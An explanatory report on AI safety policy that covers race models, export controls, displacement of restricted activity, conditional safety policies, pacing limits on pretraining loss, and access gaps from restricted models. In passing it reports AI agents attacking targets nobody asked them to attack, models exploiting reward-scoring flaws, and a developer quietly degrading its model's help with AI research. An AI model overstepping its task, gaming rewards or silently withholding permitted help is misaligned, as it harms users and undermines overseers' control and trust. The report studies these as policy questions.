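The evidence about falling behind is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe while their rival chose safe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely than those behind to choose unsafe again. The researchers hadn't planned these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading the results as cause and effect.

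### From models to real companies

Some AI executives describe their situation much as Fudenberg and Koh model it. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought a joint pause would be hard to enforce. In September, Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon voiced support. These statements are weak evidence that the companies might hold back together, because it is easy to promise restraint on a condition that may never be met.

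An economic model can show the conditions under which a safeguard could backfire even if every company acts sensibly in its own interest, but not whether those conditions hold. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for instance, firms know exactly how far safety knowledge has advanced, while real companies disagree about how dangerous their own systems are. A company that thinks the danger is small may already be developing AI as fast as it can, in which case a better safeguard would give it little reason to speed up.

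A laboratory game shows how people actually behave, but only under that game's rules. The volunteers played for a few pounds, and a setback from an unsafe choice could not cost anyone else money. An AI developer's mistakes could harm the public, which might make its managers more careful than the volunteers, or less careful if they expect others to bear most of the loss. Companies also have boards, lawyers and employees who can object to a risky plan.

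Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it to start. If this is right, American companies that speed up for fear of a Chinese lead may help create the race they are worried about.

Company records would be better evidence. Researchers could check whether, after a major safety improvement, companies shortened their testing, moved releases forward or shifted computing power from safety to capability. Since AI companies are speeding up for many other reasons, the most informative case would be an improvement that some companies could use well before others.

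## Do AI restrictions move the danger elsewhere?

In most of the examples so far, people took more risk because a precaution made them safer. A restriction can also fall short because the activity it limits continues elsewhere. If one developer's AI model refuses to help someone, that person may turn to another developer's model. A company that can't buy the best chips or models in one country may obtain them in another. And a developer barred from improving its models in one way may find another way that the rule doesn't measure.

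Two numbers determine how much this matters. One is the share of the restricted activity that moves, *m*, and the other is how harmful the activity is in its new place compared with the old one, *d*:

offset = m × d

Suppose 60 percent of the people misusing a restricted model switch to a weaker one that is half as useful to them. Their switching offsets 30 percent of the restriction's benefit, so most of the benefit remains. The restriction can increase total harm only if the activity does more harm in its new place. If a third of the activity moves, that third has to become more than three times as harmful as before. Critics of a restriction often have some evidence that people moved, but much less about what happened afterward.

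### When safety work moves to another company

Most AI products pass through at least two companies. A general-purpose developer trains a model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model what happens when a regulator sets a safety standard for one of these companies or both. The order of moves is as follows:

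1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model, choosing how safe it is and how well it performs.
4. The specialist adapts the model and can improve both qualities.
5. The product earns revenue, which the companies share.

Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

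In the simplest version, customers pay only for safety. If *b₀* is the safety level the developer reaches and *b₁* the level of the finished product, the profits are:

developer: δrb₁ − c₀b₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rb₁ − c₁(b₁ − b₀)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of it, and *c₀* and *c₁* determine how expensive safety is for each company. Suppose *r* is 4, both costs are 1, and the companies split the revenue equally. (In the paper they bargain over the split, but a fixed one makes the effect easier to see.)

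| Rule | Safety added by developer | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Product must reach 1.6, specialist responsible | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Developer must reach 1.2, product must reach 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

Without a rule, each company earns 2 for every unit of safety it adds, and stops when the next unit would cost more than that. The product ends up with a safety level of 2. Adding a legal minimum of 1.6 makes the product less safe, even though it already exceeded that level. With the minimum in place, the developer can skip safety work entirely, because it knows the specialist will have to bring the product up to 1.6 anyway. The developer loses 0.8 in revenue but saves a cost of 1, while the specialist does more work for much less profit.

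In this example, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 backfires. Below 1.5, the developer earns more by carrying on as before. A minimum slightly above 2 makes the product safer, but the developer can leave nearly all the work to the specialist, whose profit falls to zero.

The last row shows why a standard for both companies can leave everyone better off. Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but keeps only half the revenue the work brings in, so each does too little. Both would gain if both did more, but neither can rely on the other to do so. Two binding standards solve this problem.

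Laufer and colleagues analyse another version in which customers also pay for performance. They find that well-placed standards can raise both safety and performance. One likely reason is that a company will invest more in a product when it can count on its partner to do the same. In the main example, which has one developer and three specialists, a standard of 1.2 for the specialists alone makes two of the three products less safe and lowers total safety. Adding a standard of 0.8 for the developer prevents these safety losses without reducing performance.

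A weak rule backfires only if the developer would have done some safety work without it and the specialist can still make a profit. If customers don't pay for safety and the developer does no safety work to begin with, there is none for the rule to displace. The model also has only one developer. In a real market, a specialist could switch to a supplier that does more of the safety work, which would limit how much of it any developer could pass on. In the model, the specialist can always make up for what the developer left out, but a company adapting someone else's AI model may be unable to repair a deep flaw in it.

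This displacement is a prediction, and nobody has yet measured it in how companies behave under an actual law. Some laws already avoid the arrangement that would cause it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both apply to developers, and OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it complies with them.

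### When punishing risky development does harm

A rule can also be too broad. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies this with the race model that the experiment with online volunteers was based on. In this evolutionary model, companies tend to copy whichever strategy has been most profitable. A careless company moves *s* times as fast as a careful one and has a probability *p* of losing everything it has gained.

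If the prize is much larger than any earnings along the way, the payoffs are simple. Two careful companies get half the prize each, and a careful company gets nothing against a careless one. Adjusted for how much sooner it finishes, a careless company's payoff is (1 − p)s times the prize against a careful rival and half that against another careless one.

Companies as a group do better if all are careful than if all are careless when ½ > (1 − *p*)*s*/2, or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. But care spreads by imitation only if careful companies do better than careless ones against an even mix of rivals. That requires ½ > (1 − *p*)(*s* + *s*/2), or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). If careless companies are 1.5 times as fast (*s* = 1.5), *p* must be above 33 percent for the group to benefit from care and above 78 percent for care to spread.

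| Chance that a careless company loses everything | Better for companies as a group | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Carelessness | Carelessness |
| 33% to 78% | Care | Carelessness |
| Above 78% | Care | Care |

Only the middle row calls for intervention. In Han and colleagues' model, careful companies can punish careless ones by slowing them down, for instance by reporting them or refusing to work with them, but doing so also slows the punisher. If the punishment is severe enough to stop both companies, careful behavior prevails throughout the middle range. In the top row, the same punishment discourages risks that would have benefited the group. The harm is greatest when punishment slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little, which is normally what one would want from a penalty.

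A regulator could avoid this by punishing carelessness only in the middle range, but would have to estimate *p* and *s* in advance, which is hard for a new technology. Han and colleagues find that rewarding careful companies with extra speed can be better, because in several situations it encourages care without discouraging useful risk-taking.

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) propose a different solution. Two companies can agree to be careful before a race, and only a company that breaks the agreement is punished. A company that refuses to sign can take any risks it likes, but then its rival can too, so refusing brings no advantage. In the model, this produces more care than punishment alone when the danger is moderate, and leaves companies free to take risks when the danger is low.

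Both papers assume that a failure hurts the company that took the risk. If it also hurts the public, the case for leaving careless companies alone becomes much weaker. If each failure harms the public by ten times what a careful company earns from the race, the threshold below which carelessness is better for society falls from 33 percent to about 4 percent. Over-regulation of this kind therefore seems a smaller worry for a frontier developer whose mistakes could kill people than for a company racing to release a better translation app.

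### What chip controls did to Chinese AI

The longest-running test of whether AI restrictions move danger from one country to another began in October 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The limit depended on both a chip's computing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the H800, which had slower connections than its best chip but nearly the same power for training AI. The department closed this loophole a year later.

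By then Chinese companies had bought many of these chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model. The model's December 2024 technical report puts the final training run at 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The report also describes software that kept the chips calculating while data moved across the slower connections.

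It is fairly well established that the export controls pushed companies toward other methods. Nvidia redesigned a chip to comply, and DeepSeek's engineers adapted their software to that chip. It is less clear how much of DeepSeek's efficiency came from the controls, because every AI company wants to spend less on computing, and DeepSeek might have found many of the same savings with better hardware.

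Smuggling is harder to measure. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips were smuggled into China in 2024. That range is too wide to show whether smuggling was a minor problem or seriously undermined the policy.

There is also good evidence that the controls slowed Chinese companies down. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of the controls, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia was selling far more. Both men had reasons to stress the shortage, but their agreement is more convincing because their interests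 were opposed.

Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models, although these are still some months behind the leading American ones. Supporters of chip export controls can credit them with that gap, and critics can point out how small it is, because nobody can observe how far Chinese AI would have advanced with unlimited access to American chips. The efficiency of Chinese models doesn't show whether the controls worked either, because DeepSeek published its methods and American companies can use them too. If a method doubles what every chip can do, a country with five times as many chips still has five times the computing power.

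The most serious predicted side effect, a Chinese chip industry that the United States would find much harder to restrict, is slower to appear. Chinese companies that can't rely on American chips have a strong reason to buy Chinese ones, and their orders help pay for that industry's growth. If the prediction is right, the United States will have traded some of its later influence for several years of advantage. Whether this is a good trade depends largely on how dangerous AI becomes in those years and what the United States does with the time.

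### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, an American developer, forcing it to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this as part of what has become a licensing system in practice, alongside an official framework under which developers voluntarily give the government early access to new models.

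Anthropic's customers could wait, use one of its older models, switch to a rival or run an open-weight model themselves. Only the last two displace use to other developers. Some customers probably switched, since many companies write software that can call several developers' models. Others had tested their products with one model and may have found it easier to wait 19 days than to test everything again. These are predictions from customers' incentives, and the dates of the order can't confirm them.

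Usage figures from services that pass requests to many different models could show whether Anthropic's share fell after 12 June, which models gained, and whether the share recovered in July. Researchers would have to allow for rivals' new releases. Lawfare notes that OpenAI had initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request. When two restrictions overlap, customers have fewer models to switch to.

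Even good figures on ordinary customers would be weak evidence about the danger. Someone planning a cyberattack has a stronger reason to look for a substitute than an office worker who wants help with a spreadsheet, so *m* is probably higher among would-be attackers. But the withdrawn models were Anthropic's most capable, and an attacker may have had to settle for a less useful substitute, which would lower *d*.

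Open-weight models complicate this, because users can remove the safeguards and no company can monitor what happens next. A person who tries one during a short ban may also keep using it afterwards. Suppose attackers did 100 units of harm a day with the withdrawn models, and the order prevented 65 of them after subtracting the harm that moved to other models. Over 19 days, it would have prevented 1,235 units. If 5 percent of the attackers then stayed with an unmonitored model that let them do 50 percent more harm than before, the order would cause 2.5 extra units a day from July onwards, which would cancel the benefit after about 16 months.

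These figures are invented, but they show how a temporary restriction could have a lasting side effect. They also suggest the order could easily have been worthwhile, especially if Anthropic or the government used the time to fix a specific weakness that made the models dangerous.

### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Developers sometimes restrict themselves. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that in September their company had paused training and evaluation of its top models "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs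 to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

That loss is weak evidence that the danger moved elsewhere, because a company falls behind only if its competitors keep moving. But OpenAI didn't quantify the loss, and it has an interest in making its restraint look like a sacrifice. It is clearer that OpenAI's own most advanced models posed less danger while the company wasn't training them, whatever its rivals did.

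Fear of losing ground has led developers to make their safety policies depend partly on what competitors do. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this line became a focus of criticism. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI's newer governance framework still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

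The argument for letting OpenAI relax its safeguards when a rival is careless assumes that dangerous users would switch to the rival. If every one of them can get the same help there, strict safeguards at OpenAI don't protect many people, and relaxing them does little extra harm. The argument is weaker if some of those users would give up, or would make more mistakes with an unfamiliar model.

The conditions also leave room for OpenAI to weaken its safeguards substantially. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95 percent of dangerous requests and the careless rival blocks 60 percent. OpenAI could drop to 65 percent and still be more protective than the rival, but seven times as many dangerous requests would get through as before. The condition about overall risk should prevent this if OpenAI applies it strictly. It may not prevent several companies from making small adjustments that add up. If each of five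 developers raises the total risk by 2 percent, each can fairly call its own contribution minor, but together they raise it by 10 percent.

Anthropic's approach has changed more. The October 2024 version of its policy required the company to upgrade its safeguards to a specified standard when a model reached certain capability thresholds. Anthropic (2026) describes the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 as a comprehensive rewrite. That version centres on published safety goals and on reports that estimate the risk from all the company's deployed models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors", which *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) retains. Version 3.1 clarified that the company can still pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it.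 Anthropic's summaries of the next two updates, in April and May, mention no change to the commitments about competitors.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that other companies may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but also argues that honesty about constraints is better than keeping promises a company won't follow. So far, the observed change is in the wording of the policies, and a general decline in safeguards is still a prediction. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, which gives outsiders one way to check that prediction.

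Conditional promises may also have benefits. They resemble the agreements in Han and colleagues' second model, where a company is careful as long as its partner is, which gives the partner a reason to be careful. This works only if a company tightens its safeguards when a rival does, but OpenAI's clause covers only loosening them. In the race experiment, online volunteers tended to choose the unsafe option after a rival had done so, which suggests that one company's adjustment could easily prompt another's.

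### A limit on one measure of progress

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way for developers to slow down together. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) recommends a measure called perplexity as a basis for shared safety standards. Developers would agree not to go beyond a certain level until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

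A language model's training starts with *pretraining*, in which it repeatedly predicts the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen before. To calculate it, a tester takes the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averages these logarithms and reverses the sign. The result is the *pretraining loss*, and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. If a model gave two tokens probabilities of ½ and ⅛, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that OpenAI uses its internal source code as the test text.

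overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the results. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. In terms of perplexity, that whole range runs only from about 2.7 to 2.0.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that loss leaves out the next stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards answers that score well. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) gives the supporting figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), using Anthropic's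 internal index of overall capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also compares GPT-4o with o3.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points with hardly any change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

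Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in training.

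In the third objection, Kaplan predicts that developers who can't improve pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A model rewarded for high scores can learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring instead of doing what people want. ifeng reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

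Developers can make large gains in later stages of training even when pretraining barely improves. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on Pachocki's post, points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all the company's progress in that time came from later stages. But no limit on pretraining existed then, so this isn't an observed case of displacement, and it doesn't show how much extra effort a limit would cause developers to put into those stages. They already have strong commercial reasons to improve reinforcement learning as fast as they can.

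The same record also contains an argument for the limit. Pretraining had nearly stalled in 2024, but it began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI reports a steep acceleration in 2026. A limit would therefore restrict more progress now than it would have in 2024.

Larsen and colleagues agree that, even with today's pretraining, later training might produce an AI researcher better than any human. They also worry about an *overhang*, progress that developers have made but not yet used. Suppose pretraining normally advances by one step a month, and research continues at half that pace during a year-long limit. When the limit ends, developers can jump six steps almost at once. They are still six months behind where they would have been, but safety researchers have to deal with six months' worth of progress all at once. Someone could also steal the unused methods and apply them without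 any limit.

They nevertheless support the proposal. An overhang makes a limit harmful only if the later burst does more damage than the extra time prevents. Omitting reinforcement learning makes the limit incomplete, but not harmful unless it takes the place of a better rule. They think an agreed limit is more likely to give developers a standard to extend. This is persuasive as long as reinforcement learning is no more dangerous than the pretraining it replaces. If Kaplan is right about the danger, *d* is above 1, and a large enough shift to reinforcement learning could make the limit harmful.

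Kaplan's answer, ifeng reports, is to track loss along with a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A developer that moved its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning would still raise its model's capability score, so the limit would still apply.

Limits on releasing a model leave a similar gap, because a developer can keep improving the model and using it internally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges this in its October roadmap and suggests that policies against releasing dangerous models may also need to address the pace of research.

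A regulator could instead limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Companies would then have a reason to describe capability research as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies change or relabel their activities to avoid it. The safest definition would count everything an AI company does, leaving no exempt category to move work into. But it would remove a company's reason to spend the rest of its computing power on safety. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt some safety work and product development, and count doubtful cases as capability research. They accept that this will sometimes restrict work that wouldn't have sped up AI progress.

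## Do limits on access concentrate AI capability in too few hands?

When a restriction on access to AI succeeds, the most capable systems stay with the people who already have them, usually a few companies and the officials they deal with. The result is *concentration of capability*, in which few organisations can use or direct the most capable AI systems. Almost any limit on access carries this risk, because a limit that keeps a powerful tool from criminals can also keep it from the rivals, academics and public bodies who might check on its owners.

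Limits can concentrate capability in two ways. An *access gap* opens when a company or government uses AI that no one else can use. *Market concentration* occurs when only a few companies can afford to supply AI. Either can exist without the other, since five competing developers could all keep their best models to themselves, and a monopolist could sell its best model to everyone.

### How a fixed cost favours large companies

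A safety rule can concentrate the market even if it treats every company alike. Suppose a rule requires audits and security measures that cost every company $10 million a year, regardless of its sales.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost of the rule | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $20 billion | $10 million | 0.05% |
| Medium | $500 million | $10 million | 2% |
| Small | $20 million | $10 million | 50% |

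If each developer would otherwise keep 20 percent of its revenue as profit, the large one would lose 0.25 percent of its profit. The small one would go from a $4 million profit to a $6 million loss, and would probably close or sell itself to a bigger company. Any developer with revenue below $50 million would lose money.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this concentration by exempting small companies. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For these developers, a $10 million compliance cost would be less than 2 percent of revenue.

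Compliance costs probably matter less at the frontier than critics suggest. A company that must spend $1 billion on training before it can sell anything is unlikely to give up over another $10 million. The price of chips would keep the number of frontier developers small even without safety rules. Fixed compliance costs are a more serious threat to companies that train smaller models or adapt other companies' models. Critics would need figures on what companies of different sizes spend on compliance to show that safety rules are reducing the number of competitors.

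### Models for selected organisations

Access gaps are easier to document, because companies usually announce whom they are letting in. The table lists the main cases of 2026.

| What was restricted | Who had fuller access | For how long | Harm to be prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | A few organisations Anthropic chose | About two months before a related public model | Cyberattacks |
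| Claude Mythos 5 | Cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers | From June, with wider access planned | Cyberattacks |
| Help from Claude Fable 5 with frontier AI development | Anthropic | From June; hidden from users for about two days | Faster progress by developers who break Anthropic's terms |
| GPT-5.6 | Organisations the US government vetted | An initial period from late June | Threats to national security |
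| GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber abilities | Trusted testers | An initial period from September | Cyberattacks |
| Unreleased models | Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI | No fixed end | Misuse and loss of control |
| New frontier models | The US government | Up to 30 days before release | Mainly cyberattacks |
| Weaknesses in cryptography | Anthropic, OpenAI and US officials | No date for publication | Attacks on encrypted data |

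Anthropic had given only a few organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview since early April, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. On 9 June the company launched two successors that share one underlying model. It made Claude Fable 5 available to everyone and gave Claude Mythos 5, which has some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model and promised a broader trusted access programme.

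Here the access gap is itself the safeguard, because it gives defenders time to find and repair weak points before attackers have a comparable tool. But defenders outside the group have to wait, although attackers may be just as interested in them. Anthropic also gained some influence over which organisations would be well protected.

For most customers, the gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was small. Fable 5 passes some sensitive requests to an older model, but Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early company data showing that more than 95 percent of sessions never involved this. In those sessions, Anthropic said, Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. But an average over sessions doesn't show which users are affected. Unlike someone planning a holiday, a security researcher outside the chosen group might hit the limit every day.

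OpenAI made a similar division in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company planned to release Astra widely but at first limit its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first release GPT-5.6 to trusted entities that the US government had vetted. OpenAI accepted this vetting but said it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default".

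### Who may use AI to build AI?

The most disputed limit of the year concerned requests about frontier AI development, such as building training systems or designing AI chips. Anthropic planned to make Fable 5's answers to these requests less useful without telling the user. In cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, Fable 5 told users when it was handing their request to a weaker model. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated the undisclosed limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

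Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's argument that recent models could speed up their own development. The company said it didn't want to help the developers "most willing to violate" its terms, which already banned using Claude to build competing models.

AI researchers were furious. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes widespread criticism, including from Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Critics feared the policy would obstruct academic work. The Next Web (2026) quotes Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect, who felt Anthropic was telling the public that "we don't trust anybody else to do AI research".

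By 11 June Anthropic had apologised and agreed to make the limits visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals.

Making the limits visible fixed a separate problem from concentration. If a researcher asks Claude to help test a new training method and the test fails, they can't tell whether the method or Claude's help was at fault when the limit is hidden. A visible limit lets them take the work to another model, but Anthropic's own staff still have an advantage.

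The 0.03 percent figure is a poor measure of that advantage. If requests about frontier AI development make up 0.1 percent of all traffic, the limit affects 30 percent of them. Even a modest advantage in AI research can also grow. Suppose a company with unrestricted help improves its AI by 10 percent a month, while a rival with restricted help improves its AI by 7 percent. If they start level, the first company is 39 percent ahead after a year and 94 percent ahead after two. These rates are invented, and the rival could get help from another developer's model. But restrictions on AI research deserve close scrutiny even if they affect little traffic, because they affect who will have the best AI later.

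### Models that stay inside the company

A company can avoid arguments about who gets a model by not releasing it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others questioned whether to train new ones at all.

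The sources were anonymous, but public results support their claim that unreleased models are far ahead. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since the nineteenth century. OpenAI used its own unreleased model to help solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Neither result shows how large the gap is in areas such as business strategy or persuasion, where a company could gain an advantage without publishing anything.

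Keeping a model internal helps prevent misuse by outsiders but does little to prevent loss of control. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills notes that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

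Some people would have companies keep their strongest AI internal but sell products based on it for business, science and mathematics. Customers might then get a drug design or a proof without being able to question or direct the system that produced it. This would spread many of the benefits of AI, but the developer would decide which problems the AI worked on.

Anthropic's pause in general releases, announced on 30 November, could widen the access gap if its staff keep using the new models. A pause in training, like the one OpenAI reported for September, does less to widen the gap because nobody gets a stronger model in the meantime.

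### The government's early look

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order requires national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The agencies must also design a framework under which developers can ask whether an unreleased model is covered. According to Lawfare, developers would give the government access to covered models up to 30 days before release.

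The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out. Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and declined to publish it.

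A company might comply with a voluntary request for early access because refusing could lead to a longer loss of sales. Anthropic had just lost the use of its two most advanced models for 19 days under an export-control order. Suppose early access delays a release by five days. If refusing raised the chance of a similar order by more than 26 percentage points (5 divided by 19), the company would expect to lose fewer days of sales by complying. Fear of damaging relations with the government would lower that threshold.

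The framework gives officials early knowledge of what new models can do, which they need to prepare for cyberattacks, but it also gives them bargaining power over AI companies. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue could extract concessions, including restrictions on free speech. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, similarly objects that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits.

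These warnings are about what an administration could do. The restricted launch of GPT-5.6 shows that the government can influence who gets a model, but it is not evidence that the government has used this influence for political ends. A secret framework and a classified test would make such abuse hard to detect. Publishing the framework's rules, while keeping the test questions secret, would let outsiders check whether officials treat companies alike.

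### Knowing which codes are weak

The access gap in December 2026 was over knowledge rather than a model. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and exactly when they found the weaknesses.

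In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published two cryptographic attacks in detail. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The different treatment suggests that Anthropic withholds findings when attackers could use them, which is a sensible policy.

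The companies gave everyone else a remedy without details of the flaws. They urged organisations to switch to newer standards based on different mathematics, and planned to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. An organisation can follow this advice without knowing what is wrong with the old methods, but it can't tell which of its systems to switch first. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) says that knowledge of the flaws is meanwhile becoming "the private holding of two AI labs" and the officials they consult.

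That knowledge could be valuable to its holders. Bitcoin depends on one kind of cryptography, and the companies did not say whether the weaknesses affect it, so anyone who knew could have traded on the answer. The National Security Agency (NSA) defends American systems but also spies on foreign ones, which is easier if foreign governments are slow to switch. However, the NSA publicly called the discoveries a significant threat and urged people to change systems, which suggests it was not trying to preserve a spying advantage.

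Secrecy may not last long either. If two companies found such weaknesses separately within a few months, others probably can too. If four other groups each had a 5 percent chance of doing so in any month, the chance that at least one would succeed within six months would be 71 percent. The access gap would then shrink, but the new group might be criminals or a hostile government, and the public still wouldn't know about the weaknesses.

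### How wide are these gaps?

The easiest part of an access gap to measure is its length. If AI's capability on some scale doubles every *d* months, people who get each model *t* months late have this fraction of what insiders have:

2^(−t/d)

If capability doubles every six months, a one-month delay leaves the public with 89 percent of insiders' capability, and a two-month delay leaves it with 79 percent. If progress speeds up to a doubling every two months, the same delays leave the public with 71 and 50 percent. A 30-day rule that seems harmless now could therefore create a large gap later.

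Besides dates, the public record of 2026 includes figures from a few companies on how many requests their limits affect. These figures are useful, but they don't measure harm or show how many cyberattacks the limits prevented, how many researchers abandoned a project, or whether smaller developers lost customers. The access gaps are well established, but most claims about their consequences are predictions.

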